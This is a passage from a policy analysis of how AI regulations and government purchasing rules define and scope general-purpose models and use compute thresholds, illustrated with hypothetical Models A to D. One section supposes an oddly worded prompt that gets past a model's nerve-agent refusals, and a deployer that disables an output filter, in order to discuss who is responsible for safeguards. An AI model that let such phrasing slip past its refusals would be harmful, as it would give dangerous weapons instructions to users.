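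Sun and colleagues argue that the proposal identifies what has been modified. It doesn't determine when a modified model becomes a new one, which they treat as a later question. They criticise Hacker and Holweg, among others, for classifying modifications as substantial or insubstantial without first saying what the model is.

### Moving a safety filter

Suppose Model A's developer trains it to refuse questions about making nerve agents. The maker of System D, the benefits assistant, runs a fine-tuned copy of A on its own servers, and the fine-tuning leaves the refusals intact. Someone then discovers that an oddly worded question gets past the refusals. The weakness is in the weights that A's developer supplied, so A's developer is the obvious company to hold responsible.

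Suppose A's developer instead supplies A without the refusals, along with a separate program that filters its answers before the user sees them. The filter keeps blocking disability claims that mention industrial chemicals, so D's maker turns it off. The same dangerous instructions can now get through, this time because of a decision by D's maker.

| How A's developer blocks the instructions | Model or system? | Who controls the safeguard? |
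|---|---|---|
| Trains A to refuse | Model | A's developer |
| Supplies a separate filter for D's maker to run | System | D's maker |
| Sells access through an API and runs the filter itself | System | A's developer |

Moving the safeguard from the first arrangement to the second shifts much of the responsibility to D's maker. The Shanghai court in the AlienChat case reasoned similarly when it convicted the app's developers partly because they had changed the safety settings. The technical label alone isn't enough, because in the third arrangement the filter is part of the system but D's maker can't turn it off.

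In the EU, A's developer would keep its own duties in all three cases. These include reducing A's systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice accepts filters as one way to do so. A developer that knew its customers could turn the filter off would have to take that into account. D's maker wouldn't become the provider of a model by turning the filter off, because doing so uses no training compute, so it would have no duties under the rules for general-purpose models.

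Sun and colleagues support a suggestion that developers state in their documentation exactly what they consider part of the model. D's maker would then at least know what it was taking over. But a developer could also use the statement to shift blame, by listing every safeguard that might fail as part of the system rather than the model.

The distinction has already affected what Clearview AI could sell. The company built a facial recognition service using billions of photographs from the internet. A US settlement restricted access to its database of faces but not to its recognition algorithm, so Clearview could still sell the algorithm on its own. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia objected to the faceprints, the numerical descriptions that the service computes from each photograph, because they count as biometric data about identifiable people.

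### European standards for general-purpose models

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission to the European standards bodies. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts the standard, and the Commission then checks it against the AI Act. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the Act only once the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, an authority that thinks such a company has broken the rules has to prove it. CEN and CENELEC have adopted ISO/IEC 22989, but that alone doesn't create this presumption.

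The Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but as of early December 2026 none appears to exist or to be in preparation. The Commission has requested standards for high-risk AI systems on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. These could help System D's maker if a public authority used D to decide who gets benefits, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. They wouldn't help Model A's developer meet its duties as a model provider. For those, it can follow the voluntary code of practice, which doesn't carry the legal presumption of conformity that harmonised standards do.

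A standard for general-purpose models is unlikely to arrive soon. ETUC reports that in September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public consultation. Those standards were already late. A month later, the board allowed drafts to skip the final vote if the consultation went well, and asked small groups of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). One of them, EN 18286 on quality management, was ready in July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) records.

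### What a management certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects the problems it finds. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that issue certificates of compliance with ISO/IEC 42001.

The certificate applies to the organisation's processes, so it doesn't show whether a model is general-purpose. Model A's developer could hold one, and so could a company whose only AI product sorts invoices. Model A's developer could also lose its certificate for poor record-keeping without the model becoming any less general. A public buyer whose contract requires the certificate therefore needs another test to find out whether the model is general-purpose.

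An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not show that a company complies with the AI Act. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions different from those of the quality management system that the Act requires, so it requested a new European standard, now EN 18286. That standard also concerns how a company works, and it was written for providers of high-risk systems. A developer unsure whether its model is general-purpose would have to consult Article 3(63) and the Commission's guidelines.

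## Government purchasing rules

Public buyers usually write their own tests and enforce them through contracts. A purchasing rule binds only companies that want the government's business, and a company that breaks one normally risks losing the contract rather than paying a fine. The rule's scope tends to depend on the product and how the agency will use it, since the buyer knows both. The main US federal purchasing rules don't use training compute, so it doesn't matter under those rules that Model A falls between the European and American thresholds.

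US federal purchasing rules reach companies in stages. Congress or the president sets a policy, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate, turns it into a memorandum. Each agency then rewrites its procedures, and its contracting officers put terms into individual contracts. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) calls such memoranda "intermediate instruments" because they convert broad principles into procedures that officials can follow. The memoranda bind agencies but give the public no rights, so someone whose claim an agency rejected with the help of AI couldn't sue for a breach of the memorandum itself.

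### The high-impact test

In April 2025 OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued two memoranda to replace two from the Biden administration. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-22, covers how they buy it. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the new memoranda kept much of the earlier structure, including the chief AI officer in each agency and the inventories of AI uses.

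M-25-21 starts from a very broad definition of AI. No system is too simple to count, however few parameters it has, although software that only follows rules written by people is outside the definition. The memorandum then picks out "high-impact" AI by its use. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

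- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, jobs and similar programmes;
- access to critical government services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

The memorandum also lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for their actions. These uses include controlling traffic, forecasting crime, assessing asylum seekers, hiring federal staff and deciding who gets benefits. An official who thinks a listed use isn't high-impact has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

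The extra duties depend on how an agency uses a model, whichever model it chooses. An agency that uses Model A to draft a newsletter has none of them. If it uses Model A to assess asylum applications, it must test the system beforehand, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff, keep people in charge, offer those affected a human review, and collect feedback. It would have the same duties if it used the much smaller Model B. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet them.

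In South Korea, a system generally isn't high-impact if a qualified person genuinely reviews its output and makes the decision. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so disputes are more likely to be about whether the AI's output was "a principal basis" for the decision. An agency could say that an AI recommendation is only one of many items in the file, which may be true but is hard to believe if officials follow the recommendation 98 times out of 100.

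M-25-21 tests whether the output is a principal basis for a decision. A footnote in M-25-22 purports to repeat that definition but changes the wording to "the primary basis". This is narrower, because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. The broader wording should apply, since the footnote is meant to repeat M-25-21, but a contracting officer who reads only M-25-22 would still use the wrong test.

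Agencies can also avoid the duties for a plainly high-impact use in two ways. A pilot is exempt if it is "of limited scale and duration", which the memorandum doesn't quantify, and if the chief AI officer approves it. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officers who grant these exemptions are also responsible for promoting AI within their agencies. The main check on them is that agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and report it to OMB within 30 days.

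A use test can cover a specialised model that most definitions of general-purpose AI leave out. The list of presumed high-impact uses includes designing or developing hazardous biological agents, so Model C, the protein designer, could count as high-impact in a federal laboratory. However, M-25-21 doesn't govern AI that agencies use for basic or applied research, unless the research is meant to develop an AI application for the agency. A government laboratory would mostly use C for research, so C would usually be exempt.

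### The exception for common commercial products

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts after that date. It covers purchases of any "AI system", a term it takes from the 2022 Advancing American AI Act. The term includes software whose main purpose is AI and other software with an AI capability "integrated" into it. But it excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", with word processors and map navigation as the examples.

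"Integrated" and "embedded" have no obvious difference in meaning, so an agency can't tell from the law alone which category its word processor falls into. OMB says agencies should ask whether the product is widely available to the public, as opposed to specialised or customised for the agency, and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. The exception seems to apply only if both answers are yes.

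| Product | Widely available? | Substantial non-AI purposes? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processor that also corrects grammar and suggests text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word processor that people use mainly for its AI | Yes | No | No |
| Public chatbot built on Model A | Yes | No | No |
| Case-management software made for one agency, with an AI search tool | No | Yes | Probably not |

The first two rows follow OMB's examples. They could describe the same product at different times, since staff might at first use a word processor mainly for typing and later mainly to ask for drafts. The memorandum doesn't specify how an agency should measure what its staff mainly use a program for, or when it should reassess this.

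The exception makes sense as a way to save work, because without it an agency might have to convene a team of specialists to buy a spelling checker. But it depends on why people buy a product, and some of the memorandum's protections address risks unrelated to that. For example, M-25-22 requires contracts to forbid suppliers to train commercial AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. The risk is the same whether an official pastes a confidential letter into a chatbot or into a word processor that sends the text to the same model. The memorandum doesn't provide this protection for exempt purchases, although other federal data rules may.

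### A definition of large language models

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models that agencies buy. The models must be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order defines a large language model as a generative AI model trained on "vast, diverse datasets" that enable it to give natural-language responses to users' prompts.

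This definition is the closest federal purchasing rules come to defining general-purpose AI. "Vast, diverse" data serves the same purpose as "broad data" in American definitions of a foundation model and is just as hard to measure. The definition uses training data as a proxy for the ability to do many tasks, because models trained on so much varied text usually have that ability. Model A clearly qualifies. So does Model B on a natural reading, since 1.5 trillion tokens from a general model is a vast and probably diverse dataset. Model C doesn't qualify because it outputs protein sequences.

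OMB's instructions for applying the order are in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December 2025 memorandum known as M-26-04. The memorandum leaves slight doubt about whether the mandatory rules cover B. Its passage on models that agencies build for themselves refers to "an LLM or small language model" without defining the difference, so a supplier could argue that B, with eight billion parameters, is a small language model and therefore outside the rules. The argument is weak because the order sets no minimum number of parameters, but an agency would have no figure to cite in reply.

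The memorandum applies to any large language model an agency buys, whatever its intended use. It does not cover national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. Unlike M-25-22, it has no exception for common commercial products. Agencies must ask about a model's development and operation even when the model is built into other software, so a word processor that includes one can be exempt from M-25-22 but subject to this memorandum.

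Agencies must ask the supplier for at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report biased or untruthful outputs. They can ask for more, including details of any system prompts, filters or fine-tuning added by a supplier that didn't develop the model. So System D's maker might have to describe its fine-tuning, even though it did far too little of it to count as a model provider under the EU's one-third rule.

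M-26-04 also treats openness differently from most of the other rules. Agencies don't have to apply the memo to a model they obtain under a free, open-source licence, although they should still check the model before using it. The exemption would be much harder to claim if a company packaged the same model and sold it to the agency as a service, because the agency would then be buying a product from a supplier.

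Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memorandum as in force since 11 March 2026, the deadline for agencies to update their procedures. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy issued its acquisition letter on carrying out the memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), in May, two months after the deadline.

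### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs large contracts that other agencies buy through, wrote a standard clause for AI in 2026 and changed the clause's scope twice in about seven months. GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. It used the statutory definition of an AI system, so it covered many kinds of AI but kept the exception for common commercial products.

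A second draft in June covered only large language models. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), it applied to contracts under which such a model would process government data, and its duties extended to every developer, operator, integrator and service provider in the supply chain. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes substantial duties for contractors that use these models to process government data. On that wording, the draft might have covered a consultant who used a chatbot to summarise an agency's report.

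GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers could use it at once and that it took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, the clause applies when the government is buying a large language model, chatbot, agent, "LLM-enabled document or productivity tool" or something similar. The language model must also be a "material feature" of the product, and government data must go into it or come out of it.

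| Version | What it covers | AI inside common office software | AI that a contractor uses internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | AI systems | Exempt | Covered if used to perform the contract |
| June 2026 draft | Large language models that process government data | Not expressly covered | Possibly covered |
| Final text | Products with a language model as a material feature, if they handle government data | Covered if it meets both conditions | Normally exempt |

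The two right-hand columns show that the clause's coverage widened for commercial products and narrowed for contractors' internal tools. The March draft exempted common commercial products, while the final text, as Will reports, expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. The drafts could cover a contractor's internal tools, but the final text normally doesn't. Under its own terms, the final clause is deleted from a contract if the contractor uses language models only on its internal systems, or if the agency neither requires nor uses the product's language-model features and those features don't process the agency's data. The clause could therefore be deleted if an agency switched off the assistant in its word processor, which is sensible because no model would then have access to the agency's data.

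The term "material feature" is looser than the two questions in M-25-22. An assistant that writes whole documents is surely a material feature of a word processor, even one with many other functions, but a model that only suggests the next word may not be.

The final text also changes which companies in a supply chain have duties. Under the June draft, Model A's developer could have been responsible just for developing the model. Wiley Rein reports that GSA removed its definitions of developers, operators and integrators, and now defines a subcontractor as a firm that handles government data in connection with the contract. A's developer is probably a subcontractor if D sends it each question through an API, but probably not if D's maker runs its own copy of A, because the developer then never sees the agency's data. Nvidia had asked for roughly this change. "Obligations should follow the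 data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer, in a comment that Will quotes.

GSA distinguishes "fully open" models, whose developers have published the architecture, weights, code and training data, from "open-weight" models, which come with published weights but not the corresponding code and data. Contractors don't have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to the suppliers of fully open models, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models. DeepSeek's R1 is open-weight because the company published its weights but not its training data. An agency that downloaded R1 under its open licence would be exempt from the mandatory part of M-26-04, but a contractor offering R1 under the GSA clause would still be subject to the foreign-control terms.

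The clause no longer contains most of its references to the Unbiased AI Principles. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, who considers the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty. But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what this meant. A supplier can work out fairly easily whether it is selling a language model, but will find it harder to predict whether an official will regard an answer about taxation as ideological.

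GSA planned to add the clause to its main family of contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, in an update scheduled for 6 November 2026. It has promised a formal rule with another round of public comment but hasn't given dates.

### A faster route for conversational AI

Meeting a definition can help companies sell cloud software to the federal government. FedRAMP, a GSA programme, checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them, and companies have often waited a long time for approval. In August 2025, it announced that it would prioritise AI services offering "conversational AI" for routine and repeated use by federal workers. Applicants also had to provide features that large organisations expect, such as central control of user accounts, and keep agency data separate.

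The priority route depends on how people use the product. A general chatbot built on Model A fits well, and one built on Model B fits just as well if officials would talk to it every day. An agent built on Model A that processed invoices overnight without talking to anyone would not obviously qualify, even though it contains the same model. System D's case is uncertain because benefits staff might consult it daily, but a version that only answers claimants isn't for federal workers.

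Companies have an incentive to meet the definition in a purchasing rule, whereas under a safety law they have an incentive to avoid it. A developer close to California's compute threshold might want to stay below it, but the maker of an image generator could add a chat window in the hope of faster approval. Mistakes also do less harm under a purchasing rule, because a service that wrongly gets priority still has to pass the security checks, and one that wrongly misses out has to wait in the ordinary queue.

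### System D bought three ways

Suppose a federal agency pays housing benefits. System D, the assistant built on a fine-tuned copy of Model A, reads each claimant's file and recommends whether to pay. Officials agree with it almost every time. The agency could come to rely on D in three ways:

1. It buys D as a standalone assistant.
2. It subscribes to ordinary office software, sold to anyone, that includes D alongside email and spreadsheets.
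3. It pays a contractor to prepare claims for decision. The contract doesn't mention AI, but the contractor's staff choose to use D.

The weights, the files and the recommendations are identical in all three cases.

| Rule | Standalone assistant | Part of office software | Contractor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22, on buying AI | Applies | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| M-26-04, on language models | Applies | Applies | Unclear |
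| GSA clause, in a GSA contract | Applies | Applies if D is a material feature | Normally deletes itself |
| M-25-21, on high-impact use | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The standalone purchase is straightforward. D is an AI product, the agency is buying it, and government data goes into it.

When D comes as part of the office subscription, it probably falls within the exception in M-25-22, because the software is widely available and has substantial uses besides AI. If the supplier had adapted D to the agency's own benefit rules, the product would look customised and the case for the exception would be much weaker. M-26-04 still applies, since it covers models inside other software. The GSA clause also applies if D counts as a material feature of the subscription. A supplier might dispute that if D is one of fifty tools and most customers never open it.

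The rules suit the contractor's case poorly. M-25-22 excludes AI that a contractor uses "incidentally", such as AI the contractor chooses to use when the contract doesn't require it. D fits this example even though it effectively decides who receives housing money. "Incidentally" evidently refers to what the contract requires, not to how much the AI matters to the people affected.

M-26-04 has a similar exclusion, but only for incidental use "for administrative purposes". Preparing benefit claims is arguably the substance of the contract, not administration. The memorandum also directs agencies to ask about models integrated into services they buy, which could include this one. The exclusion might still apply, because the memorandum's example of incidental use is again AI that the contractor was free not to use, and the agency hasn't knowingly bought a language model.

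Under its own terms, the GSA clause would normally drop out of the contract here because the contractor uses D only on its internal systems, though Will notes that a contracting officer can decide otherwise. If no officer does, claimants' files go through D without the clause's protections. Another passage in M-25-22 directs agencies to include contract terms protecting personal information whenever a contractor uses AI to handle it. Those terms would be a useful safeguard, but the memorandum doesn't govern contractors' incidental use of AI, and its text doesn't explain how the two provisions fit together.

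Only the high-impact test has the same result in every column. M-25-21 covers AI that agencies or others acting on their behalf develop, use or acquire, and it lists deciding on benefits among the uses presumed to be high-impact. Its definition of "AI system" repeats the statutory exception for common commercial products, but its definition of high-impact AI does not use the term "AI system". D is therefore high-impact inside the office software too, as long as its recommendations are a principal basis for the agency's decisions.

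This test can fail for a practical reason, which is that the agency may not know D is there. M-25-22 only asks agencies to consider making suppliers disclose their use of AI. An agency that doesn't ask can't test D, list it in its inventory or offer claimants a review of what D recommended. (A later section deals with suppliers that bundle products deliberately to avoid a rule.)

### How agencies have applied the tests

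The best public evidence comes from the AI inventories, and early ones were unreliable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined the inventories of 20 agencies in December 2023 and found that 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some inventories included uses that agencies later decided weren't AI. If officials can't agree on whether a program is AI, they are unlikely to be consistent about whether it is a principal basis for a decision.

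At the end of 2024, agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI and identified 227 of them, about 13%, as affecting people's rights or safety. The single high-impact category has since replaced the Biden administration's rights and safety categories. Agencies classified the uses themselves, so the 13% figure can't show whether they identified the right ones.

In a July 2025 report on 11 agencies, the Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. Lawfare, citing the same office, reports that the tasks range from summarising reports to delivering benefits. Lawfare also describes a language model at the Food and Drug Administration that helps review clinical protocols and identify inspection priorities.

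The use test is hard to apply to that example because one model at one agency can need two different classifications. Summarising a protocol for a scientist who then reads it in full probably isn't high-impact, but choosing which factories to inspect could be, since a dangerous factory that the model ranked low might go uninspected. That second use may become high-impact gradually, as inspectors stop questioning the ranking.

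To keep the paperwork for the latest inventories manageable, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report some uses through an online form, but they must still report every high-impact use individually. Outsiders will therefore learn most about the uses that agencies acknowledge as high-impact. A benefits office that wrongly treated D as a drafting aid might never describe it separately. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish such inventories.

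### Other governments' purchasing rules

Other public buyers also tend to look at use, content or the supplier's conduct. The European Union's model contractual clauses for buying AI, which a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025, are voluntary. They come in a full version for systems that are high-risk under the AI Act and a lighter one for the rest, with no separate version for general-purpose models. A public authority would use the full version if D decided benefit claims and the lighter one if D only explained the rules to claimants.

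The British government's guidance on AI in procurement, reissued in February 2025 as Procurement Policy Note 017, relies on disclosure. It gives buyers optional questions for bidders, including whether they used AI to write their bids and whether AI will form part of the service. A bidder that planned to prepare benefit claims with D would have to say so only if the buyer asked. When the buyer does ask, the guidance deals with the contractor's case better than the American exclusions do.

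Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses with separate wording for suppliers that use AI while providing a service and suppliers that build an AI system for the government. Under these clauses, too, the buyer should know about a contractor's own tools. The clauses apply to AI in general, so a supplier would have to consider a simple sorting program as well as Model A.

California has had purchasing rules for generative AI since 2024. The rules divide purchases into "intentional" ones, where a department sets out to buy generative AI, and "incidental" ones, where it turns out to be part of something else. For both kinds, bidders have to disclose the generative AI in what they offer, and the department's chief information officer has to assess the risk. "Incidental" therefore has nearly the opposite effect in California from its effect in Washington. Buying D as part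 of an office subscription would be an incidental purchase, but the bidder would still have to disclose it.

| Rule | What decides whether it applies | Does it single out general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | How the agency uses the AI | No |
| M-25-22 | Whether the agency is buying an AI system | No |
| Executive Order 14319 and M-26-04 | Training data and natural-language output | Nearly, through language models |
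| GSA clause | Whether a language model is a material feature and handles government data | Nearly, through language models |
| FedRAMP priority route | Conversation and routine use by federal workers | No |
| EU model clauses | Risk of the use | No |
| British guidance | Whether a supplier uses AI | No |
| Australian model clauses | Whether a supplier uses or builds AI | No |
| California | Whether the product generates content | No |

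Buyers have less need than legislators to define general-purpose models, because they can ask about the specific product they are considering. This approach works less well when the concern is a model used in many products. In February 2025 Australia ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from government devices. Because the order names the company, any official can apply it. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its models, so another company could run the same model on its own servers and sell it under a different brand, and the order wouldn't clearly cover that product.

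## How well training compute tracks capability

Government buyers usually don't need a compute threshold, but the EU, South Korea and the American states with frontier-model laws all depend on one. Their rules are based on the assumption that training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. There was a good case for that assumption in 2024, but evidence since then has weakened it, most recently in December 2026, when an Anthropic co-founder disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

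### The case for compute in 2024

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as a measure by citing scaling laws, patterns researchers have found across many training runs. As developers use more compute, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls predictably. Models with lower loss tend to be better at useful tasks, and more capable models can do more damage. Each of these links is imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

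They preferred compute anyway, largely because it is known early and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also tracks cost. At 2024 prices, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a threshold spares most small companies.

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute only as an initial filter, then choose safety measures based on tests of the model's abilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. But testing after a filter can correct only one kind of mistake, because the tests will show when the filter has picked out a harmless model, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that the filter misses.

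### Better models from less compute

Hooker (2024) doubted that training compute was a good proxy for risk and thought thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler, partly in response, argued that the relationship would probably weaken gradually. But their claim that more compute gives a better model applies only "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", and a law has to compare models from different companies and years, which don't share an algorithm.

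Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development. Yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

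Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. What takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / 3^t after t years. That equals 10^25 when 3^t = 10, so

t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. The last column shows the same calculation for Model A, the efficient leading model, which took 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^26 to Model A's compute |
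|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 13 months |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 8 months |
| Fivefold | 1.4 years | 5 months |

Hardware gets cheaper too. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If the computation needed for a given capability also falls to a third each year, a capability that cost $70 million to reach in 2024 would cost about $3.5 million 2.1 years later.

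Distillation can break the link between compute and capability much faster than better algorithms can. Model B, the small student model, used about 1/667 of model A's compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, better algorithms would take almost six years to make A's abilities achievable with B's compute. But B can acquire some of those abilities as soon as A has generated B's training data.

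Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar techniques, applied after pre-training, can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would. They still advised regulators to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and developers repeat it so often. The EU's systemic-risk test and California's law also count later training, but the total still barely reflects these improvements. If fine-tuning adds 1% to a 10^25 FLOP training run and improves the model as much as five times the compute would, the official total rises only to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP.

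A model can also do better if its operator uses more compute to run it. Reasoning models, for example, write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. At two operations per active parameter per token, A needs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 4 × 10^17 to write a million. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one can't, but A's training compute is the same in both cases.

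### How many models pass each threshold

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI has listed 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that it thinks fall below that threshold but can't confidently rule out. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision.

| Threshold | Models above it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
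| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 by May 2025 | – |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 by mid-2025, possibly up to 55 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | At least 2 by mid-2025, one of them uncertain | About 30 by the start of 2027 |

The first count and the last forecast are from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and the forecast for 10^25 is from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The counts omit well over a year of releases. They also count models built on the same large training run as one, so a regulator that included every fine-tuned version would count many more models.

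When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses that relationship to estimate compute for the others. In checks on known models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

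These estimates are poor evidence that compute tracks capability, because the method depends on that assumption. They will also be too high for models from unusually efficient developers. If A's developer kept its figures secret, this method might well put A above 10^26, because A performs as well as models that are above it.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels its least certain figures "Speculative", meaning that they could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. The true value behind a speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP could therefore be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which could put the model below the EU's threshold or far above California's. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, the uncertain model in the table's last row, is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and is labeled speculative.

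Early forecasts were quite accurate. Epoch AI had projected that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported that no known model had yet passed that level, but xAI's Grok-3 did in February 2025, with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Growth since then is much harder to see. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year on average since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have grown about elevenfold in the year and a half after Grok-3. But in the summer of 2026 the largest known run was still Grok 4, which used less than 10% more compute than Grok-3. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing the figures, or they may have found ways to improve models with less compute.

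Epoch AI forecast 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by January 2027, with about 10 in a slow scenario and about 80 in a fast one. It is too early to check this forecast. Anthropic's disclosures make the lower part of the range more plausible, but one company's models aren't enough to confirm it.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people generally overestimate how much compute it takes to train Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. They include models that advanced the frontier of AI capability.

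Less than two years earlier, Anthropic had told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to Mollick's account, which the blogger Willison quotes. Some of the 2026 releases may be much bigger, since McCandlish's statement covers only "most" of them.

McCandlish didn't name the models below the line or give a figure for each. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. It is still unclear whether they include the compute used to generate synthetic data, or to train a larger model from which a smaller one learned. Under the EU's rules, compute used to generate synthetic data can count, but compute used to train the larger model doesn't.

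In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and now thinks a quarter of that would fit the statement. Half of the reduction comes from assuming that Anthropic trained them at a higher numerical precision, at which the same chips perform fewer operations. Even a well-informed outsider who guesses the precision wrong can therefore put a model on the wrong side of California's threshold.

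The disclosure is good evidence because Anthropic has the training records. McCandlish also accepts that publishing the information harms Anthropic competitively, and expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic considers its training more efficient. But investors may be pleased to hear that a company can train leading models cheaply.

McCandlish's claim about the Hugging Face incident is weaker. He says the 10^26 threshold left the break-in outside regulation, but he also says Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, and the models involved were OpenAI's. California's narrow definition of a reportable incident would probably have excluded the break-in anyway.

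backslashN worries that proposed international agreements relying on monitoring large computing clusters could miss a dangerous model trained on a cluster too small to be monitored. Nesov is less worried and thinks the risk depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. For example, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and algorithms have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Both the 3 × 10^26 figure and the threefold efficiency gain are guesses.

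### Lowering the threshold

The simplest remedy is to lower the compute threshold. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, combined with a test of the developer's size. That threshold would cover Model A.

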